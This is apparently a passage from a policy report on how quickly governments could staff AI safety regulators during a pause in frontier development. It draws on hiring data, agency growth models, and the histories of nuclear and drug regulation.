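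Two of IFP's assumptions matter for the case for a pause. The $84 million covers a centre that tests models and advises the rest of government. It doesn't cover licensing officers, inspectors or lawyers to bring cases, because they aren't part of the AI Action Plan. IFP also expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can move on to other work. That would be a fair assumption if frontier development paused, but while it continues, new models outgrow old tests, and some of the 70 people who build evaluations would have to keep rebuilding them.

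IFP argues that even $84 million is modest. It calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain spends on the task. This looks too high. UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, and the US federal government spends around four times as much as the British one, so the American equivalent would be roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a broader measure of British spending. On either estimate, Britain spends far more for its size.

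No sound figure exists for what the companies spend on safety, which would be a better comparison, but their total research spending gives a sense of scale. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, spends as much as CAISSI's yearly appropriation in less than four days.

### Europe and other countries

The EU has a body with enforcement powers, the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only some of them supervise developers, because the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide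 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date enforcement of these rules would begin.

The European office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but its planned staff is only a little larger. If a lack of technical skill turns out to limit its work, the European case will show what happens when a government writes the law before it has the evaluators, the reverse of Britain's approach.

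Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes, according to The Star, and Australia's opened only this year. Canada committed C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget, or about C$10 million a year, which gives its institute a budget comparable to CAISSI's. China, France and India built theirs largely as networks of existing organisations, so their headcounts would depend on who was included, and growth rates would mean little.

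### What headcount leaves out

CAISSI's staff count leaves out its access to models and the help it gets from other organisations. Thirty people with early access to a model can learn more about it than three hundred without it. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that CAISSI has agreements with three frontier companies that give it privileged access to models before and after release. The companies also waive their terms of service so that its staff may try to break the models' safeguards. CAISSI chairs a taskforce that draws specialists from the National Security Agency, the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, and more than 290 organisations belong to its research consortium. With this help, the centre has kept producing work. NIST currently lists a joint exercise with UK AISI and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps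 people carry out a task.

When access depends on a developer's agreement, the developer can also withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 months after UK AISI had tested its predecessor. UK AISI has no regulatory power and the companies don't tell its researchers how they train their models, and doubling its staff would not change either fact.

Computing is easier to buy. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, which don't appear in its £66 million budget. IFP's plan for an $84 million centre allows about $5 million a year for computing. Comparing the two budgets therefore understates how well equipped UK AISI is, at least for tests its staff can run on public computers. It would still depend on developers for access to closed models.

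### Can the early growth continue?

UK AISI grew 62% a year over two and a half years, faster than most established agencies could hope to grow, but it started from about 30 people. It added a net 28 technical staff a year. If it keeps adding 28 a year, its growth rate will fall to 28% in the next year, 22% in the year after and 18% in the third.

| Technical staff at UK AISI | 28 more each year | 62% growth each year |
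|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| After two years | 156 | 262 |
| After five years | 240 | 1,100 |

Growth of around 25% a year seems a more reasonable expectation for Britain than 62%, unless the government raises the budget. A new body can fill its first posts with people who already wanted such a job, and it has no recruits to train before its first managers arrive. Later it must replace leavers as well as grow. The budget also limits growth. At IFP's cost per head, £66 million would pay for about 190 people, and an institute of 115 growing at 62% a year would pass that in little more than a year. British salaries are lower than American ones, so the money would pay for more than 190 people, but not for 1,100.

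The growth rate affects how long a pause would need to last. A government that starts with a quarter of the capacity it needs would take 6.2 years to build the rest if its capacity grew 25% a year, and 3.4 years if it grew 50% a year.

CAISI is still about as small as UK AISI was in 2024, so UK AISI's early growth rate is a fair guide to how fast CAISI could grow with enough money. Starting from 33 people and growing at that rate, 62% a year, CAISI would reach 120 staff in 2.7 years and 450 in 5.4. At 25% a year, it would take 5.8 and 11.7 years. The faster rate would require about $24 million in the first year and $39 million in the second, so the White House's request would cover the first year but not the second. If CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million, where it has been since 2024, it would not reach 120 staff however long a pause lasted.

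## How fast can a new government agency grow?

The US government takes roughly a year to hire a specialist and train them to work independently. This delays growth but doesn't cap it, because an agency can recruit fifty people in the same few months it takes to recruit one. The number of experienced staff who can choose and train the newcomers often limits growth more.

### From a funded post to useful work

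The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the steps a federal agency usually takes before it can advertise a job. Congress decides how many people the agency can afford, and under an October 2025 order a hiring committee inside the agency must also approve each vacancy. Personnel staff then analyse the tasks and skills involved and give the job a title, grade and salary under government-wide standards. They can reuse an old analysis for a familiar job, but they need a new one for a job unlike any other in the agency, as many jobs in AI evaluation would be.

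The agency then advertises on USAJOBS, the government's vacancy website. Announcements for all but the most junior posts include four essay questions, including one on how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders. Applicants must usually be US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign AI researchers.

Officials check that applicants are eligible and qualified, rank them, and send the best to a manager for interview. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of open competitions relied only on applicants' ratings of their own skills and a personnel officer's reading of their résumés. Since May 2025, agencies have had to use at least one technical or alternative assessment in each competition. This should help them pick better engineers, but an agency needs someone who already understands the work to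 write and mark the test, unless it pays an outside firm to do it.

Hiring took an average of 101 days across the US federal government in fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years before, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits other agencies for Congress, took about 103 days to fill its most important kinds of post in fiscal 2024, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General's *Time to Hire* (2026). The goal for the executive branch is 80 days. GAO's own calculations had left out about 30% of these recruits and used inaccurate start dates, so other published averages may also be inexact.

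Security vetting partly overlaps with these steps. The table gives recent durations for posts that need the highest level of vetting, which includes Top Secret clearance.

| Stage in the United States | Days |
|---|---|
| Manager's request to accepted offer, all posts | 55 |
| Accepted offer to first day at work, all posts | 46 |
| Preliminary vetting decision | 24 |
| Full vetting, fastest 90% of cases | 148 |
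| Target for full vetting | 75 |
| Top Secret clearance, average of all cases | 243 |

Most of the vetting figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The council recorded a fall in vetting time from 205 days to 148 in a single quarter, but the backlog of investigations has since started to grow again. The 243-day average that ClearanceJobs reported includes slow cases that older statistics left out. Investigators take 97 of those days, and officials then take another 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance.

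Most recruits don't have to wait that long to start. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of people under vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A new evaluator could test public models during those months and join the classified work later.

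The government publishes no standard training time for AI evaluators. If a recruit needs six to twelve months of supervised work before running an assessment alone, hiring and training together take about nine to fifteen months from the manager's request. Learning to judge a whole company takes longer. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually need three to four years to earn the commission that qualifies them to lead a bank examination. If the post is not yet funded, the agency must first get the post into a budget, which US agencies start to prepare about 18 months before the fiscal year begins.

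European governments have had similar delays. Britain's vetting service aimed to complete mid-level security clearances in 25 working days and top-level ones in 95, but the National Audit Office reported in January 2023 that the service was missing both targets. The European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that the EU's general recruitment competitions took about 13 months just to produce a list of suitable candidates. The EU's AI Office avoided these competitions by hiring technology specialists on temporary contracts.

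### Pay ceilings and the exceptions to them

The ordinary federal pay scale ended at $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or up to 50% with approval from the government's central personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But total pay normally can't exceed $250,600, so an engineer at the top of the scale reaches the limit with a bonus of 28%.

Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute. The institute wants the government to hire more AI experts, so it has a reason to stress the gap between government and industry pay, but Karpf also saw entry-level salaries of around $400,000 advertised. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

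US agencies already have several ways around the ordinary rules, which the same brief describes.

| Power | What an agency can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Skip most of the formal ranking for technical AI posts, through 2028 | It doesn't raise pay |
| Critical position pay | Pay more than $250,600 | OPM must agree |
| Excepted service | Recruit specific people outside the usual competition | OPM must exempt the posts |
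| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost | It doesn't cover AI companies |
| Public-private exchange | Borrow staff from companies for a fixed term | Only the Pentagon has it |
| Highly qualified experts | Ignore both the hiring rules and the pay scale | Only the Pentagon has it, for a limited number |
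| Special government employee | Take on experts who keep their outside jobs | 130 days a year |

The Federation of American Scientists noted that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 didn't know about the flexible hiring powers open to them. Several of these powers are also better suited to hiring advisers than regulators. An engineer who works 130 days a year for the government and the rest for an AI company could help design a test, but could hardly decide whether that company deserves a licence. Secondees from universities have fewer conflicts of interest and need less training, but they take what they learned with them when they leave.

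Britain has dealt with part of the problem by adding a technical allowance to civil service salaries. With this allowance, UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000. That is far less than AI companies pay, but much more than most British officials with similar experience earn.

### The losses of 2025 and the Tech Force

While these powers were available, the US government's cuts in 2025 pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). In March 2025, the government closed 18F, a team that built digital services for other agencies, as Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported.

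Fortune (2026) reported that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, while about 122,000 joined it. The great majority of those who left resigned or retired, and about 17,000 lost their jobs in formal staff reductions. Thousands of those who left were on probation, with less than a year in their jobs. A young, growing agency has an unusually high share of probationary staff, so cuts that fall on the newest staff would damage it more than they would an older agency.

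Along with these departures, agencies faced a hiring freeze and a limit on replacing staff. A February 2025 order called for a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four people who left, with exceptions for areas such as national security. Under that limit, an agency of 100 people that loses 15% of its staff a year would shrink to 79 in two years, whatever its budget.

In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 early-career engineers for two-year posts, possibly by the end of March 2026. Salvador and colleagues report that it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. In March, agencies received the first two lists of candidates who had passed the central screening, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May, the programme had hired 180 to 200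 people, but only 10 of them had started work. About 500 had started by mid-November, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026) and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

About 70 people had expressed interest for every engineer who had started by November. Many would not have been suitable, but a shortage of applicants can't explain much of the delay. Nextgov/FCW traced the delay to agencies' personnel offices, which were unsure which rules applied, weren't used to choosing from a shared list, and had other work to do. Scott Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process".

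The Tech Force still did well by past standards. An earlier government drive to hire AI specialists brought in about 250 people in the year from October 2023, and the last class of the US Digital Corps, a similar program for young technologists, had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Higher pay probably helped, since Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows at $86,000.

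Experienced managers were harder to get. OPM arranged for about 40 companies to train recruits and lend managers, who could keep their deferred pay from the company while in government. In May, only three or four of these managers were in the process of joining. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the recruits lacked the experience normal for their grade. A regulator that hired this way would have plenty of capable juniors and few people to supervise them.

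The dismissals may also have made experienced people wary of working in government. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit for the Tech Force after firing technologists who were now "very nervous about working in government", according to PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026). The White House's science adviser replied that the companies' involvement made this programme different.

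In June 2026, President Trump removed civil service protections from about 8,000 posts, mostly in the top grades. The posts include senior policy adviser roles at NIST, the agency that houses CAISSI, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). The administration says this will make officials more accountable and poor performers easier to remove, but Democrats and unions fear political firings.

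Salvador and colleagues argue that agencies hire too cautiously because they find it so hard to dismiss anyone. If so, weaker job protection could speed up recruitment. But the order mainly affects senior policy and management staff, who train others and sign unwelcome findings. Any gain in hiring speed for ordinary engineers is therefore likely to be small, and a regulator might find it harder to keep the senior people it most needs.

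### Why money alone doesn't remove the limit

Higher salaries attract more applicants, but experienced staff still have to choose the good ones, explain how the agency's tests work, and check their early findings. Suppose that choosing and training one recruit takes a quarter of an experienced person's working year, and that experienced staff can spend 15% of their time on it. An agency with 100 experienced staff then has 15 person-years available, enough for 15/0.25 = 60 recruits a year.

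If 15 of the original 100 leave during the year, the agency ends it with 145 people, or 45% growth. At the same rate it would have 210 after two years and 305 after three, and it would reach 500 after about 4.3 years (ln 5/ln 1.45). These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the results vary with them.

| Recruits each year | Leavers each year | Annual growth | Years from 100 to 500 staff |
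|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of staff | 15% of staff | 45% | 4.3 |
| 80% of staff | 15% of staff | 65% | 3.2 |
| 60% of staff | 25% of staff | 35% | 5.4 |
| 40% of staff | 15% of staff | 25% | 7.2 |
| 60% of staff | 50% of staff | 10% | 16.9 |
| Always 60 people | 15% of staff | Falls towards zero | Never |

An agency of constant size that gave everyone a two-year post would lose roughly half its staff each year. An agency that can hire only 60 people a year, whatever its size, levels off at 400 if 15% of its staff leave each year, because at that size 60 people leave annually.

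The 45% case is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that recruits can choose and train others as soon as they arrive. After one year, 60 of the 145 staff, or 41%, would be new. If staff need at least a year's service before they can choose and train others, the agency has 174 staff after two years instead of 210. Its growth settles at about 26% a year, and it takes about 6.6 years to reach 500 staff. Early departures slow growth further, because the agency loses the scarce staff time it spent on hiring and training those people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 33,802 federal employees quit in fiscal 2023 with less than a year's service.

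An agency could grow faster if it paid enough to hire experienced people. Training a senior evaluator might take only an eighth of a trainer's year. The agency could then take on 120 recruits per 100 staff and grow by 105% each year, reaching 500 staff in 2.2 years. It could also pay contractors to run the recruitment. This is a good reason to relax the pay ceilings, and it means that growth rates aren't fixed. But the agency could grow this fast only while there were enough experienced people to hire, and very few people anywhere have evaluated frontier models for dangerous abilities.

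### How five new regulators grew

The records of new agencies suggest which of these growth rates are realistic. The staff numbers below are approximate.

| Body | Growth | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA), US airport security | Almost nobody to 55,000 in about a year | Routine work, short training, freedom from ordinary hiring and pay rules |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), US pollution control | 5,700 in 1971, 8,400 in 1972, 9,100 in 1973 | Whole units moved from other departments |
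| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), US consumer lending | 660 in September 2011, 970 a year later, 1,300 in 2013 | Transferred staff, independent funding, higher pay |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US auditors | Over 100 at the end of 2003, more than twice that a year later, 800 after a decade | Fees from companies, pay outside the civil service |
| Ofcom's online safety group, Britain | 350 by October 2023, about three years after ministers chose Ofcom for the job | A large existing regulator, its own pay scales, hiring before the law passed |

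The TSA is the best evidence that a government can grow an agency very quickly. Congress created it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. It met the deadline for passenger screening. But screeners needed only 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours of practice. A contractor handled most of the recruitment, and the contract's cost rose from about $100 million to more than $700 million. Many screeners started work before the agency had finished checking their backgrounds, and in 2003 it dismissed about 1,200 of them.

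An AI regulator could copy some of this for work that follows a written procedure, such as checking registrations or comparing a data centre's power use with its declared activity. It couldn't train someone in a hundred hours to judge whether a model is hiding an ability. If it hired many unsuitable people and gave them access to unreleased models, they could also do much more harm than at an airport checkpoint.

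The EPA could start work almost at once because President Nixon assembled it from existing units, including the water pollution office at the Interior Department and the pesticide regulators at the Agriculture Department. Within weeks of opening in December 1970, it gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to stop breaking water pollution rules. It grew by about 46% in the next fiscal year, but by only 9% the year after. Few of its first employees were new to government, so its fast start is weak evidence of how quickly a government can create expertise it lacks.

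The CFPB and the PCAOB are closer comparisons for an AI regulator, because both had to recruit professionals whom banks and accounting firms also wanted. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it each year, and its salaries follow the Federal Reserve's higher scale. Its staff grew by about 47% in the year to September 2012 and by about a third the next year. It also took examiners from older bank regulators, so it opened with staff who could train others.

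The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, isn't legally a government agency. It charges fees to the companies whose auditors it inspects and sets its own salaries, and in its early years its board members earned more than $450,000. It began limited inspections of the four largest accounting firms in 2003, its first year. It could recruit quickly partly because it could draw on a large profession, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen had just put thousands of experienced auditors out of work. After 2004, its growth slowed to an average of about 14% a year.

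Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had about 1,000 staff when ministers gave it responsibility for online safety, so adding 350 people over three years strained it much less than it would have strained a new agency of 100. Existing managers could run the recruitment, and Ofcom could hire from technology companies without following civil service pay scales. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first main duties on companies did not take effect until March 2025, by which time Ofcom had built much of its team.

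For specialist work, growth of 45% a year seems achievable for a year or two under good conditions. On the approximate figures above, none of the five sustained that rate for long, and most had advantages that CAISSI lacks. CAISSI depends on yearly appropriations and ordinary federal pay. Like Ofcom's team, it belongs to a much larger agency, NIST, but few people elsewhere in NIST could train an evaluator of frontier models. About 25% a year therefore remains a better default estimate, with 45% as the estimate if Congress provides steady funding and freedom over pay.

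Transferring staff would help most at the start. In the 45% model, an agency that begins with 200 experienced people reaches 500 about 1.9 years sooner than one that begins with 100. Over a two-year pause, an agency that started with 100 would grow to between 174 and 210, and one that started with 200 to between 348 and 420. In the United States, the extra hundred would have to come largely from the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories, which would then have fewer people for their own work on AI.

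## How long did nuclear and drug regulators take to mature?

Staff numbers show how fast an agency hires, but not when it can do its job. One way to compare regulators across decades is to date five steps:

1. A statute gives the agency power over the industry.
2. The agency makes its first licensing decisions.
3. It has a standing inspectorate.
4. It judges companies by technical standards that experiments or long experience have tested.
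5. It is independent of the officials who promote the industry.

The table shows when these steps happened in two American industries. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated civilian nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

| Step | Nuclear power | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1954 | 1906 |
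| First licensing decisions | 1956 | 1938 |
| Standing inspectorate | By 1964 | 1907 |
| Tested technical standards | From 1971 | 1970 |
| Independence from promoters | 1975 | 1940 |

The dates for technical standards are the most debatable. The AEC first required companies to build plants to generally accepted engineering codes in 1971, and the FDA defined what counts as a proper drug trial in 1970. The FDA never had a duty to promote drug companies, but until 1940 it was part of the Department of Agriculture, which also served food producers. By these dates, the nuclear regulator took 21 years to get from its first statute to the last of the five steps, and the drug regulator took 64. The drug regulator took 32 years if we count from 1938, when the FDA first gained the power to keep a drug off the market.

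### Nuclear power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors. It also gave the AEC three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. These jobs proved incompatible, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own account.

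The AEC set up a regulatory staff soon after the 1954 Act and was issuing construction permits by 1956. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could start building before all the safety questions were answered. The AEC also set radiation exposure limits quickly, publishing a draft in 1955 and making the limits binding in 1957, because it could take them from a private expert committee that had been refining such limits for two decades.

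Nobody had comparable standards for reactors, so the AEC reviewed each application individually. Its experience shows that an agency can start licensing a technology long before it can judge whether that technology is safe. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than the others available. The AEC's advisory panel of outside experts found "insufficient information" to be confident that the reactor could run there safely. The AEC's chairman had meanwhile told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners voted three to one to grant a permit labelled "conditional". The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

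The Detroit case led Congress's atomic energy committee to ask whether a separate agency should regulate reactors. Its staff advised against this, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the expert panel permanent in 1957 and required it to publish its findings. At a meeting in 1970, the AEC's chairman and its head of regulation remarked that the agency had been predicting since 1955 that regulation would be split off "in five or ten years", according to *Containing the Atom*, a longer history that the NRC reprinted.

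### When the orders surged

American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Applications to the AEC rose from an average of 4.3 a year in the first half of the 1960s to 18.3 a year over the next six years. Companies were also designing plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one much above 200, so the AEC's reviewers, like the designers, had to extrapolate from smaller plants.

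The regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, or about 7% a year, in an agency of around 7,000 people. From 1965 to 1970, the staff grew by about half while its caseload grew sevenfold. If we measure capacity by staff and need by caseload, the ratio of capacity to need fell to 1.5/7, or 21% of its 1965 level. That is about as fast as in the earlier example of AI development without a pause, where the ratio would fall to 24% in five years.

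Money was a large part of the problem. Presidents Johnson and Nixon capped federal hiring from 1968, and the AEC's chairman appealed to Nixon in person for more regulatory staff, with little success. Congress's auditors at GAO found that the AEC spent about $14 million, or 0.6% of its $2.3 billion budget, on regulation in fiscal 1971. Reviewing an operating licence took an average of 21 months that year, twice as long as in fiscal 1967, although the AEC issued only a handful of these licences a year.

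GAO also found that the rush of applications had slowed the work that would have made reviews faster. The AEC's reviewers were experienced engineers, but they had no formal training programme and no written instructions. Only one person was working on a standard review plan, and he had other duties. Project leaders estimated that 50 to 80% of the first questions they sent to applicants asked for missing information, which a standard application form could have requested at the start.

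The AEC created a division to write technical standards in 1967. By November 1971 the agency had issued 18 safety guides, and an official told GAO that the agency needed 66 more, along with thousands of codes and criteria. The division spent only 20% of its staff time on standards in fiscal 1971, because managers gave priority to individual applications. At the average pace since 1967, about four guides a year, the remaining 66 would have taken about 17 years. If the division had spent all its staff time on standards and therefore written guides five times as fast, it would have needed about three and a half years.

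This is good evidence that officials who don't have to judge new products can write the rules for judging them, which is one part of the case for a pause. But the gain would probably have been smaller than fivefold, because reviewers learned from applications which questions a guide should cover.

### A test that didn't exist

Other delays came from a lack of knowledge. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC relied on the thick building around a reactor to contain any accident. As reactors grew, its expert panel began to worry that a core could melt through the floor if it lost its cooling water. A task force confirmed in 1967 that the building might not contain such an accident. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into an overheating core, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that the system would work.

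The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this kind of accident since the early 1960s. Poor management, a design change and budget cuts delayed it. The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to its breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

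The result contradicted the calculations that reviewers had been relying on, though it did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed in many ways from a real reactor. The AEC issued interim rules within months, then held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, which produced 22,000 pages of transcript. The test reactor did not simulate a loss of cooling with a nuclear core until December 1978.

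### The split of 1975

The AEC's regulatory staff began to grow quickly only after July 1971, when a federal court ruled that the agency had neglected its duty to assess environmental effects. The ruling also interrupted licensing. The new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. He told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles, and he added reviewers.

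Critics of nuclear power had long attacked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for promoting the industry it regulated. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon also wanted a separate regulator, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. His successor, Gerald Ford, signed the law splitting the AEC in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025).

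The AEC had 540 regulatory staff in 1971, and about 1,970 people moved from it to the NRC. That implies growth of roughly 40% a year, although some of them may have come from other parts of the AEC. The budget grew even faster. *S. 1716*, a White House memo (Cannon, 1975), gives the NRC's authorised spending for fiscal 1976 as $222.9 million, 16 times what the AEC had spent on regulation five years earlier. Inflation and new duties explain some of the increase. Even so, an agency that had seemed unable to hire in the late 1960s more than tripled its staff in under four years once the government wanted it to grow.

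### Medicines

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials in the Department of Agriculture bureau that later became the FDA seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs and prosecute the sellers. Companies did not need permission to sell a drug. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims that a drug would cure a disease. Congress amended the law the next year to cover such claims, but officials had to prove that the seller meant to defraud buyers.

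FDA officials asked for a stronger law in 1933, and Congress argued over it for five years. In the autumn of 1937, during that debate, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug without testing it on animals. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required companies to test a drug's safety. Officials could seize the product only because the company called it an elixir, a word that implied alcohol, and the product contained none. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the remaining bottles.

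The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in June 1938, required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a deadline the agency could extend to as many as 180. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal includes a similar default for AI models.

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. This rule nearly let a dangerous drug through in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier and was one of eleven physicians reviewing drugs, four of them part-time. She thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors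 abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

In October 1962, less than three months after newspapers reported Kelsey's role, Congress required companies to prove through controlled studies that new drugs worked, and ended approval by default. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, on safety grounds. Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of the drug industry had already put an effectiveness rule on Congress's agenda, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass it.

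The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA reviewers were already asking in the 1950s whether drugs worked, because they could not judge whether a drug's risks were acceptable without knowing its benefits. The 1962 law partly confirmed what the staff had taught themselves to do, which makes the FDA's development look less abrupt. If Carpenter is right, an agency can build some of its skill before it has the matching legal power, though it needs a steady flow of applications to learn from and some power to delay them.

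### The backlog and the fees

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether these drugs worked, and the academy's panels finished their reports within about three years. The FDA took much longer to act on the reports, because manufacturers demanded hearings and sued. It did not define an "adequate and well-controlled" study in its regulations until 1970, and in 1972 a court ordered it to speed up. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided.

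An AI regulator that began licensing would inherit a similar backlog, made up of models that companies already sell. A pause would stop frontier developers from adding to it. But most of the FDA's delay came after the scientists had reported their findings, so a larger technical staff would have shortened it only a little.

By the late 1980s, the FDA had mature methods but too few people to apply them, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies a fee for each application in return for a promise to meet deadlines. The agency hired several hundred reviewers and nearly doubled its drug review staff within about a decade. Typical approval times fell to about a year by the late 1990s. The FDA could absorb so many recruits because it already had experienced reviewers and written procedures, which a new AI agency would lack.

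The deadlines may have led the FDA to miss some safety problems. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the finding is plausible because a deadline gives reviewers a reason to leave questions unanswered.

### How much of the delay was necessary?

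Some of these delays came from work any government would have had to do, and others from a lack of money or political will. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

| Interval | Years | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statute to first permits, 1954–56 | 2 | Necessary work |
| Draft to binding radiation limits, 1955–57 | 2 | Necessary work |
| Plan for a cooling test reactor to its first nuclear test, early 1960s–1978 | About 15 | Hard engineering, made slower by budget cuts |
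| First study of a separate nuclear agency to the NRC, 1957–75 | 18 | Politics, with a real shortage of experts at first |
| FDA's request for a new law to the 1938 Act | 5 | Politics |
| First modern randomised drug trial to the effectiveness law, 1948–62 | 14 | Mostly politics |
| Effectiveness law to a definition of a proper trial, 1962–70 | 8 | Partly necessary work, partly low priority |
| Effectiveness law to the end of the review of older drugs, 1962–84 | 22 | Mostly litigation and slow enforcement |

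The intervals overlap, so they can't be added together. For nuclear power, perhaps half of the 21 years was avoidable. Congress could have created a separate regulator in the early 1960s, and the AEC could have given its standards division enough staff to do its job. But nobody could have written good standards for large reactors in 1954, when no such reactors existed.

Companies could have tested drugs for safety long before 1938, and a simple animal test would have exposed the poison in the elixir. But reviewers had no equally reliable way to judge effectiveness until the late 1940s, when British researchers ran the first modern randomised trial, of the antibiotic streptomycin. The delay in regulating effectiveness was therefore mostly scientific until that trial and mostly political afterwards.

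Congress moved quickly once a scandal broke, passing the 1938 Act about eight months after the first elixir deaths. In both 1938 and 1962 it already had bills to work from, so the disasters mainly helped win votes. A pause would give officials time to draft bills, but drafting did not delay either law.

Disasters also taught regulators what to look for, so the time before them shouldn't all be counted as wasted. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Regulators had expected a serious loss of cooling water to start with a large broken pipe, but this one started with a stuck valve, and the operators made it worse by turning down the emergency cooling. The NRC then tightened operator training and posted at least two inspectors at every site. But similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, and the NRC could have learned much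 of this from them if someone had collected the reports.

### Can a new regulator copy the old ones?

A modern government can save decades by copying the separation of regulators from promoters, the independent panel of experts, the ban on approval by default, and the fees that pay for reviewers. It originally took 18 years to work out that the agency promoting an industry should not also license it. The AI proposals of 2026 already borrow several of these four features.

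A regulator can also copy technical standards where they exist. The AEC adopted radiation limits within three years because others had already done the research, and Congress could demand controlled drug trials in 1962 because doctors knew how to run them. An AI regulator could borrow much of its cybersecurity inspection and incident reporting from other industries.

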